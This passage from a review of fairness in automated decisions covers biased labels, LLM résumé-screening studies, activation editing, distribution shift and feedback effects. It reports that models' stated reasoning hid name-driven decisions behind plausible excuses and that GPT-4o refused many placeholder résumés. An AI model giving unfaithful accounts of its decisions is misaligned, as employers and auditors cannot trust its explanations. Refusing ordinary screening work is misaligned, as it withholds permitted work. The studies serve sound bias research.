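Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a neural network to predict the callbacks. To reduce the bias, they equalized the two age groups' callback rates in the training data by deleting some of the older applicants who hadn't received a callback. They then had each model select the top 16% of the test applicants and compared false positive rates.

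On the employers' original labels, the corrected random forest seemed to favour older applicants slightly, with a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points lower for younger applicants. The researchers then repaired the test labels by changing some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. On the repaired labels, the same model's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. For the neural network the gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Repairing the training labels too reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points but made it slightly worse at predicting callbacks.

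The experiment's design justifies equal callback rates, but it can't be used to identify which individual labels were wrong. Sariola and colleagues chose which labels to change with a model that estimates how much each applicant's chance of a callback would rise if they were younger. The published procedure changes the rejections of older applicants with the smallest estimated rise, although the paper's reasoning implies it should change those with the largest. This may be a misprint, but the size of the gap depends on which rejections are changed.

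The models were also weak predictors. Given one résumé that got a callback and one that didn't, the neural network ranked the first higher only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study is therefore good evidence that biased test labels can reverse an evaluation's conclusion, but much weaker evidence of how large the hidden gap would be in a typical hiring system.

### What a shared benchmark can establish

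A benchmark can show whether a method reduces the gap it targets under favourable conditions, when the test data resemble the training data. If the method fails there, a company has little reason to expect it to work on applicants who differ from past ones. Benchmarks also expose practical problems, such as long training times and models that fail to converge. Because the data are public, other researchers can check whether an improvement came from the fairness method or from a better underlying model, as Cruz and Hardt did.

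Researchers can use datasets with controlled bias to establish which kinds of bias a method corrects, but a company still has to find out which kind it has. Relabelling may help if its managers underrate women, but could make the model less fair if the only problem is that its records leave out many of the weaker women. An average ranking of methods over many datasets would not help the company choose between these cases.

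Benchmarks are therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist of methods, ideally using datasets whose group sizes, base rates and proxies are similar to those in the company's own data. The company would still need to compare the shortlisted methods on its own applicants, using an outcome it has reason to trust.

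## Reducing bias in language models

The methods in the last three sections rely on a table of past cases, a label to predict and usually a score. A company that screens applicants with a language model may have none of these. It sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a job description and a résumé, and the model answers "yes" or "no". To reduce bias, the company can add an instruction against it to the prompt, or remove names and other signs of group membership from the résumé. Anyone who controls the model can also train it further or edit its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

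### Instructions against bias

Instructing a model to avoid bias takes almost no effort, and early tests suggested that it was enough. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tested a language model on paragraph-long scenarios in which it had to decide, for example, whether to hire someone or grant them credit. Telling the model that race, gender and age must not influence the decision removed nearly all the bias. Veldanda and colleagues reported a similar result that year with real résumés under different names.

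In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) adapted both tests and then made the prompts more like a real employer's. They took up to 120 résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name, pronouns and email address, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions: a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, Tamkin and colleagues' longer warning, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring.

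With short prompts, the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. The researchers then added a company's name, the location of the jobs and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model recommended interviewing the Black candidate than the White candidate with the same résumé, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured White candidates.

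| Model | Short prompt | With details about Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. They sometimes appeared even with the short prompts, where GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points.

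No instruction worked best for every model. With Meta's details, Tamkin and colleagues' warning left a race gap of 4 points in Mistral, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15 points. In Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 11 points and the legal reminder left 6. Some of this variation is noise, because each figure is based on 220 to 240 pairs. The experiment did not test the models without an instruction, so the instructions may have reduced the gaps even though they did not remove them.

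The gaps were hard to predict from the prompt. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Details about Palantir, for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction. With details about General Motors and a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, Mistral's race gap was 5.7 points, half its size with Meta's details, while Gemma-2's rose to 5.3 points. Asking Gemini for one or two sentences of reasoning before its answer nearly eliminated its gap on the Meta prompt, but adding the top-10% rule brought the gap back to 7.4 points.

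Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the stated reasoning revealed the bias. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent group changed, and again found none. One résumé described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. The model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", calling her skills transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé, citing his military background and an outdated résumé format. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so an employer would have to compare decisions across matched pairs to notice the bias.

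In a more recent experiment, an instruction to ignore gender failed to remove bias even without a page of company culture in the prompt. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. After an instruction to disregard name and gender completely, they still scored 0.14 points higher, and the reduction was not statistically significant. A ten-point score can register preferences too weak to change a yes-or-no answer, which may be why this bias appeared with a fairly simple prompt. The experiment tested only one wording of the instruction.

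Other wordings have not done reliably better. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested a statement about diversity and a request for reasons on older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither reduced bias consistently, and the request for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) showed with examples that asking "could you be wrong?" after an answer can make a model point out its own stereotypes, but did not measure the effect on decisions. An employer could also give the model a less consequential task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias when models had to decide but very little when they summarised.

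### Which groups the models favour

With Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, language models on average favoured Black and female candidates. Human employers, by contrast, tend to favour White candidates over Black ones. In a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names.

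*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used that experiment's design to test 14 language models on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black or White, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in whether the name was male or female. The table shows some of the gaps in callback rates, in percentage points. A positive number means that profiles with White or male names had the higher callback rate.

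| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

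None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, and none of the 12 tested on gender significantly favoured men. The race gaps are much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found with company details. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the company but did not describe its culture. One model called back only 13% of candidates and showed no significant race gap, so strictness alone does not seem to create a gap.

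Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. But their evidence for the earlier generation comes from a single model, and other tests of that model have produced different results. For example, Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries covered. Model generation therefore cannot fully explain the direction of bias.

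Several studies have found bias against groups that these newer models seemed to favour, and they differ from the tests above in ways that matter:

- **Combinations of race and sex.** *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit with over 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. A comparison of all Black with all White candidates could miss this.
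- **The task.** Wilson and Caliskan found that language models disadvantaged Black and female names. They had the models retrieve résumés that matched a job, whereas the models above judged each candidate directly. In Gerszberg and colleagues' tests, models were more likely to hire women, but most of them offered women lower pay.
- **The signal and the country.** Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a group. The models favoured signs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

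The answer format can also create a false result. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had nine open models compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, the ratio of selection rates in one comparison with Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths limit. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order of the résumés, so this order effect cannot easily explain their result.

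Newer models are also sensitive to order. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found that all six leaned towards marginalised groups in hiring. But the order of the candidates affected Sonnet 4.6's choices about seven times as strongly as their group did. An auditor who always listed the same group first would mostly measure the effect of order.

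### Further training

Developers first train a language model on ordinary text (pre-training), then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers (post-training). In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared models before and after post-training to see which stage produces bias in hiring.

Researchers generated candidates for 177 US occupations and had 29 models choose between two at a time. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. In ten matched comparisons, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

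This does not make pre-trained models a fairer choice, because they barely responded to qualifications and their choices were close to the lottery in the earlier hiring example. Post-training also increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%, so part of the growth in bias came with a general increase in sensitivity to everything in the résumé. The résumés stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status outright, and the models could not declare a tie, so the effects may differ in size for ordinary applications.

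One possible explanation is that developers train models so firmly against discrimination that the models overcorrect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis, without direct evidence, after finding 22 gender biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. Wang and colleagues found some support in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. In its safety examples, passages calling for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This imbalance is consistent with post-training favouring women and Black candidates but not disabled ones, although only retraining with different examples could show that it caused the difference.

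Further training can also reduce a bias that developers target directly. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with loaded questions such as "Who is more intelligent, men or women?" They rephrased the questions, for instance by adding a hypothetical framing or swapping the order of the groups, and trained models on both versions along with ordinary questions and answers. The share of safe answers rose from 54.7% to over 88.9%. The experiment does not show that the same training would equalise interview rates, because a model can answer these questions safely by refusing to choose, which a résumé screener cannot do.

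### Removing names and other signals

Removing the name means the employer doesn't have to rely on the model to ignore it. In the Japanese study, a filter replaced every name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was bound to happen because the male and female versions of each prompt were then identical, but it does confirm that the name was causing the gap. This result excludes GPT-4o, which refused 42% of the requests containing the placeholder.

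Because real applicants differ in more than their names, Karvonen and Marks also tested for racial bias using résumés without names. They added a line about membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each recommended the candidates from the historically Black colleges 7.6 percentage points more often. A college also signals prestige and location, so race may not account for the whole gap.

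Languages and hobbies can be just as revealing. In Tan and colleagues' study, models identified ethnicity almost perfectly from résumés without names. The researchers then removed one type of clue at a time until only languages remained, and one model could still identify ethnicity. Removing hobbies and activities made gender harder to identify. Removing clues in this order did not show what the others reveal without languages, so Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language line and varied only the descriptions of community work, activities and interests. Models still identified the intended group about 76% of the time. They always succeeded when the text was explicit, but with subtle hints the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that wording can also be a clue, since gender remained predictable from German résumés written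 by language models even after names and gendered terms were removed.

A model that can identify a group does not necessarily treat it differently. When Chen and Xiao's models scored each résumé separately, the average score difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. An employer therefore has to test the model's decisions as well as what it can infer.

Removing every possible signal would also remove relevant information, such as a candidate's education or ability to speak a language the job requires, and some differences would still remain. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two models score anonymised job interviews. The models gave Indian speakers lower scores than UK speakers, and changing the names on the Indian transcripts had no significant effect. The gap may partly reflect the quality of the interviews, because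 the two groups gave different answers and the Indian speakers were all students aged 18 to 23. But if it reflects bias against a style of English, removing names would not help.

### Editing activations

Editing changes how the model represents the résumé without changing the résumé itself. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each word or fragment as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. If the vectors for Black and White candidates differ mainly along one direction, moving them all to the same position along that direction should make race harder for the model to use.

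The idea comes from concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept such as gender from a model's representations. One such method, LEACE, makes the average representation of each group identical, which prevents any linear classifier from recovering the group. Adversarial training, described earlier, has a similar goal but requires retraining the model. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which works while the model is running:

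1. Run the model on example texts about two groups and average its activations for each. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁. Divide each number in the result by that number's usual standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary widely do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction u.
3. Find each average's position along u by multiplying it by u, number by number, and adding up the products. This is the projection, written r · u. The neutral position b is the midpoint, (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) / 2.
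4. For each new activation v, compute

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

and let the model continue with v′ in place of v.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages were (8, 6) for texts with White names and (0, 0) for texts with Black names. The difference is (8, 6), which has length 10, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages project to 10 and 0, and b is 5. The table shows the edit applied to one résumé under two names.

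| | Activation | Projection | Shift | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name | (9, 3) | 0.8 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 9 | −4 × (0.8, 0.6) | (5.8, 0.6) |
| Black name | (2.6, −1.8) | 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1 | +4 × (0.8, 0.6) | (5.8, 0.6) |

The edited activations are identical because the originals differed only along u. In a real model, names also change the activations in other directions. The edit doesn't remove those differences, so some bias can remain.

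Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender, at every layer and for every word or fragment. They found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' artificial scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés. The next table gives the results for the prompts with Meta's details. The last column shows the change in the share of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after | Change on MMLU |
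|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |

The edit also worked in the college test, even though its directions came from texts that did not use colleges to signal race. This is the best evidence that the models had been responding to race in that test. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit slightly overshot, turning a 7.6-point gap in favour of the historically Black colleges into a 2.1-point gap against them.

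Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, which is true of the averages over the four instructions but not of every individual result. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In Mistral, the acceptance rates for Black and White candidates became nearly equal mainly because the rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. Gemma-3 12B accepted both groups at higher rates than it had accepted either before. The experiment had no independent ratings of the candidates, so it cannot show whether the new decisions were better. An employer who used the edit would have to check which candidates the model accepts and might need to make the prompt more or less strict.

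The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the information about race or gender that the model uses. Nguyen and Tan earlier erased a race-related subspace from two small models, but this reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), thoroughly removing a concept that a model encodes in a more complicated way often means neutralising a large part of the representation, which can make the model less useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off. In a test on short biographies, its method removed about as much information about gender as competing methods but kept predictions of people's professions roughly 13 to 18 percentage points more accurate. That test used BERT, an older type of model that turns text into a representation for other programs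 to use, so the gain may not carry over to a chatbot making hiring decisions.

Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and only two genders, men and women. Reducing bias by age or disability would require separate examples and a separate direction for each. Their prompts described "mid-level information technology roles" without a detailed job description, so the edit's effect on a more specific comparison of skills is unknown. The four edited models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

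Editing also requires access to the model's internals. An employer can edit an open model that it runs itself, but an employer that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini can change only the prompt and the résumé, and would need the developer to make the edit.

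## Why a fairness result can fail to carry over to deployment

A model can pass a fairness test and then treat groups unequally in use. Adding a company's details to a prompt created racial gaps in language models' hiring decisions. When a model scores applicants from a table, the new applicants may differ from those in the test, or the test may have lacked outcomes for some people. Recruiters may also follow the model's advice more closely for one group than another, and the model's decisions may change the population it later assesses.

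### When the applicants or the job change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a system on and the data it meets in use. Its effect on a fairness measure depends on what has changed. In the shared example, the model selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 380 of 1,000 from B. Suppose that A stays the same while B changes in one of three ways:

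- The base rate falls (label shift). Only 20% of applicants from B are now qualified, instead of 30%, but qualified and unqualified people look the same to the model as before.
- The inputs change (covariate shift). Fewer applicants from B have the kind of record that the model selects, but any given record is as good a sign of being qualified as it was.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes (often called concept drift). The same people apply, but the job now requires a different skill. Of the qualified people the model selects from B, 60 no longer qualify, while 60 of the people it rejects now do.

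| Change in B | Selected from B | Impact ratio | TPR | FPR | Qualified among selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 63% |
| Lower base rate | 320 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Different inputs | 280 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 63% |
| Different job | 380 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 47% |

With the lower base rate, B's selection rate falls from 38% to 32%, but equalised odds still holds, so a company that monitored only error rates would notice nothing. When the job changes, the selection rates stay the same because they don't depend on outcomes, while the model now misses 40% of B's qualified applicants. (With different inputs, the last column stays at 63% only because the example treats all the selected records as equally good. With a range of scores, it could change too.)

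Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give general conditions under which a fairness measure stays the same. The demographic parity gap does not change if the inputs keep the same distribution within each group. The equalised odds gap does not change if, within each group, the inputs keep the same distribution among qualified and unqualified members separately. Both conditions hold if more people from group B apply but they resemble B's earlier applicants. The guarantee that a mitigation tested only on the original data will carry over is mostly limited to cases like this, where only the mix of groups changes.

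A shift in the data can also turn a harmless input into a proxy for a protected attribute. *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness* (Motta, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,000 loan applications in which income was unrelated to age and approval depended on income. A model trained on them gave age almost no weight, and was accurate and fair to applicants over and under 40. The researchers then made younger people earn more on average and made approval depend on age as well. The original model became less accurate and less fair, although the overall distribution of incomes had not changed. Retraining it to improve either accuracy or fairness made the other worse.

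### Medical models in new places

Real shifts often combine several of these changes. Schrouff and colleagues studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient information, trained on 12,024 cases from two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

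To find out what had changed, the researchers first compared the patients' ages and sexes and found that the Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, some medical conditions were more common in the Colombian group and others were less common. The photographs differed even when patients also had the same condition, so none of the conditions for stable fairness held.

Their other case shows that a mitigation can reduce bias in one setting and increase it in another. They trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, using 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general units, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. In both, accuracy differed between age groups by up to about 7 points, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and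 more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise odds across age groups. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where the equalised odds gap also rose, from 5 points to 16.

These are only two cases. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the question more broadly, using 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together) and six training methods, including group DRO and adversarial training. The researchers compared how often the models missed disease in each group, first on other Boston X-rays and then on five collections from elsewhere in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

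On the Boston data, an ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping accuracy similar. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but the fairest models in Boston were not reliably the fairest elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five, weakly positive in three, and at least 0.5 in the other eight. It reached 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs.

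A fairness result from one hospital was therefore often informative, but no one could tell from that hospital's data alone when it was. This supports the modest claim for deployment-like testing, that a good result needs to be confirmed where the model will be used, but not the stronger claim.

A gap between groups can open even when a model gets worse for everyone. One model, trained on Californian X-rays to recognise patients with no disease, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

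Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to use only the original hospital's data to choose a model that would stay fair elsewhere. They tried to predict each patient's age, sex or race from the model's internal representation of the X-ray. Among models with acceptable accuracy, those whose representations contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes this information, did best of the six methods. The published p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples, so they greatly overstate the evidence from 42 combinations of dataset, task and grouping. Removing information about the group can be a mistake where group membership directly affects the disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

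### Fairness drift

A model can also become less fair in the place it was built for. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term fairness drift for performance that changes over time by different amounts in different groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using records of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

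The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but it lost more for Black patients, so a gap emerged. The readmission model's performance also declined overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable. All three models were more accurate for women than for men at the start, and these gaps widened. Yet the pneumonia model's predicted risks became more equally reliable for men and women, because they became less reliable for men.

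The researchers also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever overall performance deteriorated. Recalibration brought the accuracy gap between men and women almost back to its original size for readmission and reduced its growth for mortality. For pneumonia, it had no effect on the accuracy gap, but it improved the predicted risks more for men, who had 91% of the operations, and so undid the narrowing of the gap in the quality of those predictions. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, so any single one could be due to chance. The study is better evidence that fairness can drift in several directions than of how fast it drifts.

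### Outcomes recorded for only some people

A fairness test can give the wrong answer even if nothing changes after it, because organisations often learn outcomes only for the people they selected. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) started with records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in the United States. They could use only defendants who had been released before trial, since nobody knows whether those who stayed in jail would have missed court or been rearrested. After they also limited the data to Black and White defendants, 47,141 remained.

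In the hiring example, suppose that half of B's qualified applicants have conventional careers and half don't. The model selects 96% of the first half and 64% of the second, so its true positive rate is 80%, the same as for A. But the company has mostly hired people with conventional careers, who make up 90% of the qualified employees from B in its records. On these records the model's true positive rate for B appears to be

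0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 64% = 93%

If A's records are representative, the company would conclude that the model favours qualified people from B. More records of the same kind would only make the company more confident in this wrong conclusion.

De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, correct such estimates using a second dataset. It has to represent the people the model will assess, but it doesn't need outcomes, so a list of all applicants would do. The method works as follows:

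1. Assume that qualified people come in several types, each with its own typical inputs, and that unqualified people do too. The types are the same in both datasets, but their proportions may differ.
2. Estimate the types and their proportions by alternating between two steps: calculating how likely each person is to belong to each type, and updating the types to fit.
3. Weight each recorded person by how common people with similar inputs are among all the group's qualified (or unqualified) members, divided by how common they are in the records.
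4. Recalculate the true and false positive rates with these weights.

In the example, qualified people with conventional careers get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and those with unconventional careers get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The corrected rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 96% + 0.1 × 5 × 64%, which is 80%. The drawback of the large weight is that a few unusual employees now determine much of the result. If the company had never hired anyone with an unconventional career, no weight could correct the estimate.

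In simulations with severely unrepresentative records, uncorrected fairness measures were off by 25 to 40 percentage points on average. Corrected measures had much smaller errors, which grew only slightly as the records became less representative. However, the simulated data satisfied the correction method's assumptions, and the researchers gave the method the correct number of types.

The researchers then applied the method to MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The variants with known effects come from patients whose ancestry the database often omits. The second dataset contained 851,704 variants from the general population, each seen in only one ancestry group. A comparison was still possible because one version of the method needs group membership only in this second dataset.

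Every estimated gap between Europeans and the four other groups was below 2.1 percentage points. The largest was in predictive parity, the share of variants flagged as harmful that really were harmful, which was 84.0% for variants seen in Europeans and 82.0% for those seen in Middle Eastern people. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of unfairness. That conclusion depends on the assumption about types, and nobody has the full outcomes needed to check it.

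### How people use the advice

Many systems only advise a person, so a fair score does not guarantee fair decisions. Green and Chen tested this with 554 people recruited online, who estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants, including their race, and some participants also saw a risk score. The researchers measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

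influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the score, and t and c are the average estimates of people who saw it and people who did not. If people without the score estimate a 30% risk, the score is 50% and people who see it estimate 42%, its influence is 12 / 20 = 0.6.

The score had about the same influence for Black and White defendants when it was lower than participants' own estimates. When it was higher, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for White ones (0.54). Participants also set their estimate above the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White ones. Race did not explain these higher estimates once the researchers accounted for criminal history and other details. Participants seem to have counted previous convictions twice, since the score already included them.

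The practical effect was small. When the score was higher than a participant's own estimate, it raised the estimate by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score also made estimates more accurate for both races, by similar amounts. The participants were not judges, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which began requiring courts to consider risk scores in 2011. The scores recommended immediate release without bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back, and racial disparities did not change. Judges may therefore ignore a score or follow it unevenly, and an audit of the score alone would detect neither.

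Better predictions may not lead to better decisions. Officials also have to weigh other goals, which a risk score may cause them to neglect (Green and Chen, 2020, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*).

### Decisions that change the population

Decisions can also affect the people a system assesses later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The average change in a group's score is

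Δμ = Σx π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in their score if they do.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 100. A loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Consider a group of 1,000 people in which the 300 safest borrowers each have an 80% chance of repaying, the next 200 each have a 50% chance, and the next 100 each have a 40% chance.

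| Loans to the group | Expected change from the last loans added | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | +20 points each | +6 points |
| 500 | −25 points each | +1 point |
| 600 | −40 points each | −3 points |

If a bank had to select this group at another group's rate of 60%, it would leave this group worse off, even though it would pass a test of demographic parity on the day it made the loans. Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged. In some situations, equal selection rates cause a decline while equal true positive rates do not. In this model, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. However, it may lend too little to help the group much.

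The fairness criteria do better if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who benefit. The model covers only one round of decisions and assumes a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, so it probably understates the harm of refusing people who would have repaid.

Over several rounds of decisions, lower scores can lead to fewer approvals. *FairSense* (2025) simulates this kind of feedback. The strength of the feedback depends on factors such as the approval threshold and how far a default lowers someone's score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a training method that looks for the most accurate model whose predicted later effects stay within chosen limits. The method needs a measure of how earlier decisions affected each person in the data, which a lender or employer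 using its first model is unlikely to have.

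## Whether standard bias tests predict what language models do in use

Developers usually report a language model's bias as its score on a standard set of short questions. Few users would type such questions, so the score helps an employer only if it predicts how the model behaves when it writes, summarises or ranks. Researchers have begun to check whether it does by giving the same models standard tests and more realistic tasks.

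### What a standard test asks

One of the most widely used tests is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. An item in its style might read: "A man and a woman from the accounts team missed Monday's meeting. Who was at home with a sick child?" The possible answers are the man, the woman and "cannot be determined". Only the last is justified, so a model that regularly picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. Another version of the item adds the missing fact, such as that the man's son had a fever, to test whether the model then picks the man.

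Word-association tests began with older models that gave every word a fixed vector. Researchers measured, for example, whether the vectors for occupations were closer to the vector for "he" or "she". With a chatbot, the tester can instead supply an unfinished sentence, such as "The pronoun that comes to mind when I hear 'long hair' is", and compare the probabilities the model gives to "he", "she" and "they". *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) uses prompts like this.

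*Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic both tested early models on the bias benchmark BBQ, and that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 mentions it. But *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) describes templated and multiple-choice tests as increasingly saturated, meaning many models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart.

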